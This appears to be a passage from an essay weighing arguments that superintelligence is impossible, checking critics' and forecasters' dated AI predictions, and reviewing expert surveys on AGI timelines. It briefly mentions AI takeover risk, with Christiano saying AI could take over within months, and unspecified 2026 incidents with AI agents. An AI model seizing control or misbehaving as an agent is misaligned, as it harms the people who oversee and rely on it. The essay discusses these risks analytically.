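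*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to complexity theory. A physical process on Earth produced beings with human language. If producing them is computationally intractable, then either hard problems have fast solutions or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This doesn't directly refute van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't work by matching records of human behaviour, but it makes it harder to argue that every route to intelligence is intractable.

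The evolution of human intelligence could plausibly have been a very unlikely event. Even if intelligence arose on just one planet in a trillion trillion, the people asking how they evolved would be on a planet where it did. Evolution also took billions of years and involved an enormous number of organisms. Human existence therefore shows that intelligence is physically possible, but it is much weaker evidence that engineers can produce it within a century or two.

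It also shows nothing directly about minds better than ours. Chalmers bases his second premise on the idea that people will create AI by a method they can improve, such as programming or machine learning, and that the improved method will produce a more capable system. He recognises that this could fail, because intelligence might have a ceiling not far above the human level, or each improvement might bring less than the one before.

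The blogger Gwern quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who thinks the difficulty of building a mind probably grows faster than its intelligence, so doubling the intelligence would more than double the work. If the difficulty rose with the cube of intelligence, a mind ten times as intelligent would take 1,000 times as much work. That would slow progress a lot but not stop it. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues from the physical reality of computation. Hardware does have physical limits, but a brain runs on 20 watts, so those limits can't rule out human-level thinking.

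It would be surprising if human-level thinking were the upper limit. Birth limits the size of a baby's head, and neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. People also die after a few decades, taking most of their expertise with them. A machine would face none of these limits, and its owners could copy it. Suppose somebody builds a machine only as good as a typical expert. Ten thousand copies, each running ten times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 expert-years of work in a year. That is as much as 10,000 experts could do in ten years, which is near the lower end of Genewein and colleagues' standard. The copies would have to coordinate well, and some experiments can't run faster. Bostrom might not count them as one intellect, since he excluded companies and the scientific community. But the example doesn't require a machine that thinks better than a human expert.

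### What each argument would exclude

The table grants each argument its premises, including the doubtful ones.

| Argument | What it excludes, if sound | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel (Lucas, Penrose) | A computer that fully matches human mathematical insight | Computers that are better at nearly everything else, or machines that are not computers |
| Complexity (van Rooij and colleagues) | One method, learning to act like a person from examples | Superhuman systems that don't imitate people |
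| Complex systems (Landgrebe and Smith) | Any machine as intelligent as a person, and so superintelligence | Narrow AI that people use as a tool |
| Chinese Room (Searle) | Understanding or consciousness from a program alone | Superhuman performance without understanding |
| Many kinds of thinking (Kelly) | One definition, a position on a single scale | A machine that is better on every scale |
| Intelligence tied to its setting (Chollet) | A sudden intelligence explosion | Superintelligence that develops gradually |
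| An ill-defined term (Bender and Hanna) | One definition, or the lack of one, in companies' claims about AGI | A machine that passes a test somebody has stated clearly |
| Ignorance (Hattiangadi) | A well-founded forecast that it will arrive by 2030 | Superintelligence at any date, including 2030 |

Only Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out superintelligence outright. Lucas's would come close if superintelligence required every kind of insight that people have, but Bostrom's definition requires only superiority in virtually every field. Kelly's would rule it out if he could show that no amount of computing power can overcome the trade-offs between kinds of thinking.

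The case for impossibility depends mainly on two claims by Landgrebe and Smith. The first is that a machine must model complex systems far more accurately than people do to be as intelligent as they are. The second is that no future mathematics will make such models possible. Human beings are a counterexample to the first claim, since they get by with rough models, and Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved the second.

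## How have the critics' predictions fared, and who has changed position?

Only a working superintelligence could refute Landgrebe and Smith outright, so their claim may go untested for a long time. Forecasts with dates are easier to check, and critics and people who expect superintelligence soon have both published many of them. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the two groups' records. On the whole, people with short timelines have better predicted what AI would be able to do, while critics have better predicted how slowly it would replace workers such as drivers and radiologists.

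### Two forecasting contests

In 2022, 169 people entered a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions that the organisers have scored so far.

Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that, by 2025, an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these four forecasting questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave 24.6%.

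The four results are much weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because faster progress in language models raises all the scores together. Multiplying each group's four probabilities as if the results were independent gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. On the Olympiad question alone, the ratio is less than 4 to 1.

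Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts' better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly, though the climate experts and the AI experts were presumably different people.

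The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust, but participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much danger they expected by 2100. The next questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

In the second contest, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people with short timelines. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

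| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
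| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were good, although OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores while the survey was still open, which helped later respondents somewhat. The median respondent overestimated public concern about technology roughly threefold. Epoch AI was most struck that people who were more bullish than almost anyone else still underestimated the companies' revenue by half.

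Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, so forecasting next year's test scores well doesn't require a short timeline. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued for timelines of several decades partly because he thinks test scores are a weaker guide to real work than others assume. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the same point, writing that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, "but more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Epoch AI thinks the results largely support this but notes that the revenue figures count against it.

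### What the critics got right

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus disagreed. At the start of 2025 he predicted with high confidence, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, that AGI would not arrive that year, that AI models would earn little or no profit, that AI agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses, and that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI. The last prediction was a reply to Geoffrey Hinton, who had predicted in 2016 that AI would soon outperform radiologists.

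In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He was right about AGI and radiologists, where famous people had predicted the opposite. But some of his other predictions were very safe, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue and that models would still make things up. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether his level of confidence was right. With less confidence, he predicted that the big AI companies' valuations could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October.

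A much larger count, davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, used Claude and ChatGPT to check 2,218 claims from Marcus's blog against the evidence up to March 2026. It found that Marcus was right more often than wrong, and most accurate when he pointed to a specific technical fault. This is useful evidence that he describes today's systems accurately, but weaker evidence that he predicts well, because identifying a model's fault is easier than predicting how long it will last.

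Gary Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was plainly wrong if he meant that systems based on deep learning would stop improving much. He says he meant that making language models bigger would bring diminishing returns, and he regards remarks by industry insiders in late 2024 as confirmation. This narrower claim has held up fairly well, since much of the later progress came from training by trial and error and from letting models reason before they answer. But few people who read only the essay's title would have expected AI systems to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

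Marcus's record on money is mixed. He admits he was "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round. He has been right so far that most of the companies would not make a profit from their sales. In November he still thought AI earned too little to justify the investment. Revenue has grown nearly fivefold in a year, so that could change quickly, but it hadn't by the dates he gave.

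Marcus has also challenged his opponents to bet on their forecasts. In 2022 he and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa offered in Fortune to bet Musk $500,000 that Musk was wrong about AI's future. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about a list of hard tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027. Marcus thinks that no system completed more than four of them in 2025, and that perhaps none completed any.

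Rodney Brooks has tracked his predictions for longer. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up well and that he was, if anything, "a little too optimistic". He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already written the key paper. Both predictions were right, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. These grades are his own, and some of his excess optimism was about rockets rather than AI.

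The critics' predictions have fared best on driverless cars. General Motors closed its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. Brooks considers Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, the only operator with a clear lead. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver, so anyone who said that could never happen was wrong. But its cars still need help from staff. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, the cars sent staff requests to confirm what they should do at some junctions. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Brooks grades such cases separately because the public thinks the system is fully automatic when people are still helping it.

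### How the AI 2027 forecast moved

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics himself, says it has held up surprisingly well and that the record on capabilities seems to favour people like Kokotajlo over many of their critics. The scenario seems weaker on propaganda. Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared", and the expectation that it would be apparently came from the 2021 scenario. A story with hundreds of details is hard to grade fairly, because a friendly reader can decide afterwards which details mattered.

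*AI 2027*, the later scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), contains many more numbers. Its title caused confusion from the start. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. A forecast can peak in one year and still have more than half its probability in the years after it.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for the end of humanity to a later date. AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some of them had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. The forecasts had still moved later, mostly during 2025. The table shows the median dates that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland gave for AGI, which they define as AI at least as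 good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecasts changed direction again in the spring, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its AGI forecast about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than he expected.

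The group also graded the scenario itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's progress in the scenario would take about eighteen months. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. It predicted annualized revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It also reported that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario said it would by mid-2026, and that the leading American companies' security was probably worse than predicted.

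Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure overstated progress because it was based mostly on test scores and data centres. Progress was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted on the measure closest to its main claim, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. An author replied that revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

The measure that was furthest behind the schedule in *AI 2027* then moved ahead of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of that schedule. All six authors now expect that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before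 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

That is a very large change in three months. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%. This suggests that the model was wrong, that METR's estimate is too high, or some of both. METR itself allowed that the speedup could be much smaller. One of the new forecasts, early 2027, comes from keeping only the model's runs that match the November figure, so it relies on rare runs of a model that had just failed. Their simpler extrapolations, which range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, avoid this problem but mostly assume that a short recent trend will continue.

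Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a different objection. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but then grew uncomfortable with what people concluded from them. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. Many people with long timelines already allowed for that speedup, and expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI has to collect data in fields where nobody can run experiments on a computer. The METR report therefore gives them no reason to change their minds. They are in the same position as critic B, whose argument had allowed for the advance that happened.

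Companies have also made dated forecasts, and Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* expected this to be clearly false by mid-2027. It also made a more modest forecast of its own, that AI might by then make research engineering inside the companies about twice as fast. That forecast now looks too cautious, because METR's estimate suggests that AI had nearly doubled the speed of overall progress at Anthropic by October 2026.

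### FrontierMath, the Riemann hypothesis and the goalposts

Two results this autumn tested claims about what AI could not do. The first was on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of research-level problems, with answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

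The second was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude on 20 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that just before the announcement, the prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was for a solution in about 2035, down from the 2040s in July. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so informed opinion was probably somewhat less wrong. Claude hadn't expected the proof either, and had given a 0.05% chance of success within a 40-day window.

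Olle Häggström had guessed better. At a seminar in Sweden in September 2025, someone asked him whether a human or an AI would solve the problem. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, recalls answering that he would bet on AI, at least if anything happened in the near term. This was a good guess about who would solve the problem, but he didn't predict a date.

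Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the result matters because, over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody can say that AI companies just picked a famous problem that suited their models. He thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months. It also depended on Lean, which checks proofs automatically, and on a library of more than two million lines of existing mathematics written in Lean. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which was astonishing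 but didn't lead to much else.

He is probably right that AI can excel most easily in a field with a perfect checker, and he said so in 2024. Several of his other points are weaker. He writes that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician, but top mathematicians also work in pairs, and a joint proof doesn't show that either author is below human level. Alpöge says that he led the work to the right starting point and that near the end "Claude far outpaced me". Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that also writes software. Much of AI research is software that a computer can test, so Yudkowsky's worry is hard to dismiss.

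Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long and had not yet taught anyone a new technique. Alpöge had said he expected others to simplify it greatly, probably right away. Five days after the announcement, someone posted a version that cut the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

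Some people went further and denied that there was a proof at all. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes how many of them spread one woman's supposed debunking of it. Lean's maintainers had already certified the proof as correct.

Häggström thinks critics are moving the goalposts more frantically than ever. Less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told him that AI could not be creative, because no AI had *posed* a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that this standard is nearly impossible for any AI to meet today, because a question becomes famous only after mathematicians have struggled with it for years, and AI has been able to do independent mathematical research for less than a year.

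The charge is fair against that researcher, at least if he had never mentioned the standard before. It is less fair against Marcus, who had said beforehand which fields would benefit most, or against LeCun, who exempted mathematics and software from his claim that AI only repeats what people know. LeCun made this exemption only in October, after AI had done a good deal of original mathematics, so he deserves less credit for foresight. Both should now name something that AI will still fail to do by a specific date in a field without automatic checking.

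People can also overreact. In the week after the proof, the odds in a betting market rose from 5% to over 50% that somebody would settle another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028. Mowshowitz, who expects AI to advance very fast, thought 5% was too low but the jump was too large.

### Who changed their minds

The most famous changes of mind came in 2023. Hinton left Google that May and told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer believed it. One reason was that thousands of copies of a digital model can learn different things and share all of it, while people can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking and writing. He had spent years trying to make AI work more like the brain, and came to suspect that digital systems might be better than the brain.

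That July, Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. ChatGPT had mastered language much sooner than he had expected. He feared that researchers and governments might not have enough time to learn how to control and regulate such systems.

Neither of them had called such machines impossible. They moved their predicted dates earlier, which made the danger seem urgent. Hinton's argument about copies also gave him a reason to expect machines to go well beyond human level.

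LeCun is now the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned about AI. In his October interview in *Fortune*, as Forlini reports it, he said he had "zero concerns" about this year's incidents with AI agents, and separately that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to human extinction. He also called Dario Amodei "deluded" and said that telling the public AI might kill everyone was "incredibly destructive".

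This sounds very different from 2015, when he said that people should design precautions even against an unlikely and distant uprising. His opinion has probably changed less than his tone. He still thinks the danger is remote and still wants safety standards. But in 2015 almost nobody in the debate was asking to slow AI down, so supporting precautions had no downside for him. Now he has opponents who want a halt, and his company's approach to AI competes with theirs.

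80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes short timelines becoming popular among forecasters in early 2025, doubts growing later that year, and then, in early 2026, many experts suddenly predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. When Marcus repeated around the turn of the year that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, he doubted that many people would still disagree in public, but by November many did. His forecast about AGI may still prove right.

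METR's November report persuaded more people. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel, who had said models were becoming useful slowly, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain. Narayanan had already conceded in July that AGI is here in one sense.

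All these people changed their timelines or their level of worry, but none of them had said that superintelligence was impossible. Even Marcus, whose forecasts have changed least, wrote in September that machines are not superintelligent yet, "though presumably true eventually" (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Those who do call it impossible have mostly kept their position. When language models arrived, for example, Landgrebe and Smith extended their argument to cover them.

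## How many experts hold each view?

In polls that let AI researchers answer "never", the share who did ranged from 1% on a question about machines that can do most people's jobs to 41% on a question about machines with every aspect of human intelligence. Only one of these polls, in 2016, asked when people would achieve superintelligence, and a quarter of the 80 researchers who replied said never. In surveys since then, researchers mostly expect AI to match people eventually, but much later than the leading companies do.

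### Polls that offered "never"

In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer workshop that founded the field. The workshop's surviving members attended, along with many prominent researchers, some graduate students with military funding and a few theorists. On the first day they voted on when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) said never, another 50 said it would take more than 50 years, and 23 expected it sooner. The organisers didn't publish the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who published some of them.

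A much smaller share of voters said never to two related questions that day, which asked when people would understand the brain well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. On the brain's basic operations, or mental steps, 19 of 89 voters (21%) said never. On its architecture, meaning how its control is organised, 15 of 110 (14%) did. Abstentions can't explain all of the difference. If the same 123 people were in the room, at most 13 of the 50 who had said never could have skipped the architecture question, so at least 22 of them must have given a date for it.

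Those 22 people may not have contradicted themselves. Someone could expect a machine to simulate human thought without expecting it to have *every* aspect of human intelligence, which might include humour or consciousness. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense wouldn't need every aspect either, so the 41% probably overstates how many people in the audience thought superintelligence was impossible.

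Müller and Bostrom's own poll, from 2012 and 2013, produced the lowest figures. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31%) replied. They asked for the year by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that can do most jobs, and respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year. Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% chance, seven (4.1%) for the 50% chance, and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% chance.

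These figures measure different degrees of doubt. A person who thinks there is an 80% chance that human-level machines will ever exist should tick "never" only at the 90% mark, so the 16.5% includes people who considered such machines quite likely. The 4.1% thought they would probably never exist, and the 1.2% came closest to calling them impossible. Critic B, from the earlier example, gave superintelligence a 5% chance of being possible and would have ticked "never" at all three marks if asked the same questions about superintelligence.

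Another answer in the same questionnaire is a poor basis for claiming that more than a sixth of experts thought human-level AI was impossible. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". But only two respondents said that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 10%, so nearly all of the 30 must have given a date or skipped the question about dates. Some perhaps meant that no single method would be enough.

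In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. AAAI elects fellows for long and significant contributions to the field, and it sent his single question to 193 of them. The question quoted Bostrom's description of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered never. The first ten years ended this March without superintelligence, as all the respondents had expected.

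| Poll | Who answered | What "never" meant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at the conference | Machines will never simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| AI@50, 2006 | 89 people at the conference | People will never understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate thought | 21% |
| AI@50, 2006 | 110 people at the conference | People will never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | 14% |
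| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 experts from four groups | The chance of machines that can do most professions will never reach 90% | 16.5% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | the same | It will never reach 50% | 4.1% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | the same | It will never reach 10% | 1.2% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | People will never achieve superintelligence | 25% |

Doing most jobs as well as a typical person is much easier for AI than being far smarter than the best people at practically everything. We should expect more people to say AI will never do the second, even if nobody has changed their mind, so we can't conclude that denial collapsed after 2006 and then recovered.

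The pollsters also asked different people. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 came from conferences on AGI, which few people attend if they think AGI is impossible. Etzioni's fellows were senior researchers, many of whom had presumably seen earlier promises about AI fail. Only 80 of the 193 fellows responded. Even if those 80 had been a random sample, the share of all the fellows who would have said "never" could have been anywhere from about 18% to 32%.

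### The argument over Etzioni's poll

Etzioni published his results in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him count 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him.

Stuart Russell was one of those fellows. He had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised that this was taken to mean he saw no threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about threats. Müller and Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about them, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29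 replied, so this result is hardly firm either. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

They are right that Etzioni confused a late date with a lack of danger. They added that his headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, which overstates the result in the other direction, perhaps deliberately. Etzioni gave the fellows only four options. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 60% chance of ever arriving would probably have chosen a date, and someone who put the chance at 40% would probably have chosen "never", though neither would consider it inevitable or impossible.

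In a comment that BioEdge reprinted, one fellow wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never." This is about as late as a later-timeline critic's estimate can be. A summary that combines "more than 25 years" with "never" makes the fellow appear to think superintelligence is impossible.

In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he defended using data to judge the risks of AI. He didn't explain how asking experts about dates could measure their fear.

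### Surveys that ask only for a date

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, have run the largest series of surveys. For the first, in 2016, they contacted 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied (22%). Scott Alexander, on his blog at the time, Slate Star Codex, considered this a better cross-section of the field than Müller and Bostrom's sample. Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by about 2061. AI Impacts reports a forecast of 30 years for researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

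A different team repeated the exercise in 2019 with much the same result, as its new respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Grace's group got 2060 again in 2022, then 2047 in the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts recruited from twice as many conferences as in 2022, so the samples differed somewhat, but a 13-year change in one year is large.

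These dates are now outdated, but the 2023 survey's wording experiment is still instructive. Grace and her colleagues asked some people about machines that could do every *task* and others about machines that could take over every *occupation*. The two should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is made of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median dates were more than 69 years apart. A change of wording that moves the typical answer that far can presumably also move some people from "in a century" to "never".

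None of these headline dates is reported with the share of people who said "never", and the method would hide such people anyway. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the years and probabilities each person gives, then averages the curves. It uses gamma distributions, which always rise to 100%. If a researcher sees a 40% chance of human-level AI within 50 years and a 60% chance that it will never come, the fitted curve turns the 60% into late dates, and the researcher is counted as having a long timeline.

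Müller and Bostrom recorded the "never" answers but left them out of their medians, so their median for a 90% chance, 2075, covers only people who gave a year. Twenty-eight people said never, so if all 170 respondents answered, 142 gave a year. Counting the "never" answers as later than any year would move the median to the year by which 60% of those 142 answers fall, which must be 2075 or later. The change is probably modest at 90% and tiny at 10%, where only two people said never.

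Surveys can also miss deniers by telling respondents to assume what deniers dispute. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that human-level machines would exist, and asked how likely superintelligence was within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The most cited researchers gave only 50% for 30 years, but their answers don't show whether they put the remaining probability on a slower transition or on none.

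Pollsters also often tell people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This excludes wars, economic collapse and perhaps a ban, so the answers don't show how many people expect something like that to stop AI. Those people aren't claiming that superintelligence is impossible, so the assumption is useful for measuring that claim. Etzioni's question would have been better with it, because some of his 25% may have expected people to destroy themselves first.

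### Current opinion on dates, dangers and safeguards

Judging by their answers, most researchers in recent surveys seem to belong in the "possible but later" row of the earlier table. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Two thirds worked in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% chose reasoning, for example, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

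That result supports LeCun and Marcus on whether today's methods are enough, though the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the advances that critics now have to explain. The result has no bearing on whether another method would work. A less famous figure from the survey also supports Marcus's view. Among people who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a person.

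The panel itself didn't treat human-level AI as impossible. Its 24 members included Russell, Etzioni and Rodney Brooks. The chapter on robots and other AI with a body, a subject important to critics of language models, reports "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines performing at or above human level.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the best recent dates. Since 2025 it has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), its first report, found that most forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another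 quarter gave 30% or less. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis settled the question fourteen years before that deadline. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's later dates are too late, although it doesn't make 60% a bad forecast.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on almost all the desk work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. When asked to assume that the panel will reach this agreement, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

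If the overall chance of AGI is 80%, the typical expert therefore sees a 50% chance of it by about 2057, not 2050. A 50% chance overall corresponds to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% of the conditional forecast, which falls halfway between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because medians from different questions don't combine exactly. The other 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives in the next century and the chance that a panel can't agree on whether it has arrived, so it isn't a vote for "never".

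Another problem is that the institute asked people to predict what the panel would say. Someone who thinks "AGI" is a meaningless marketing term could still answer 80% because they expect most panellists to take it seriously. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticises the panel's wording and cites an example from the institute's earlier work. People who estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others, who answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

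How common researchers with very short timelines seem depends on the sample. They made up half of the junior forecasters Epoch AI described, and 90% of that group expected human-level AI by 2040. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts said superintelligence could come as soon as the following year. Journalists look for experts with something startling to say, so such reports are weak evidence of how many others agree. Still, the institute's spring survey came before METR's report and the Riemann proof, so a repeat might well find earlier dates.

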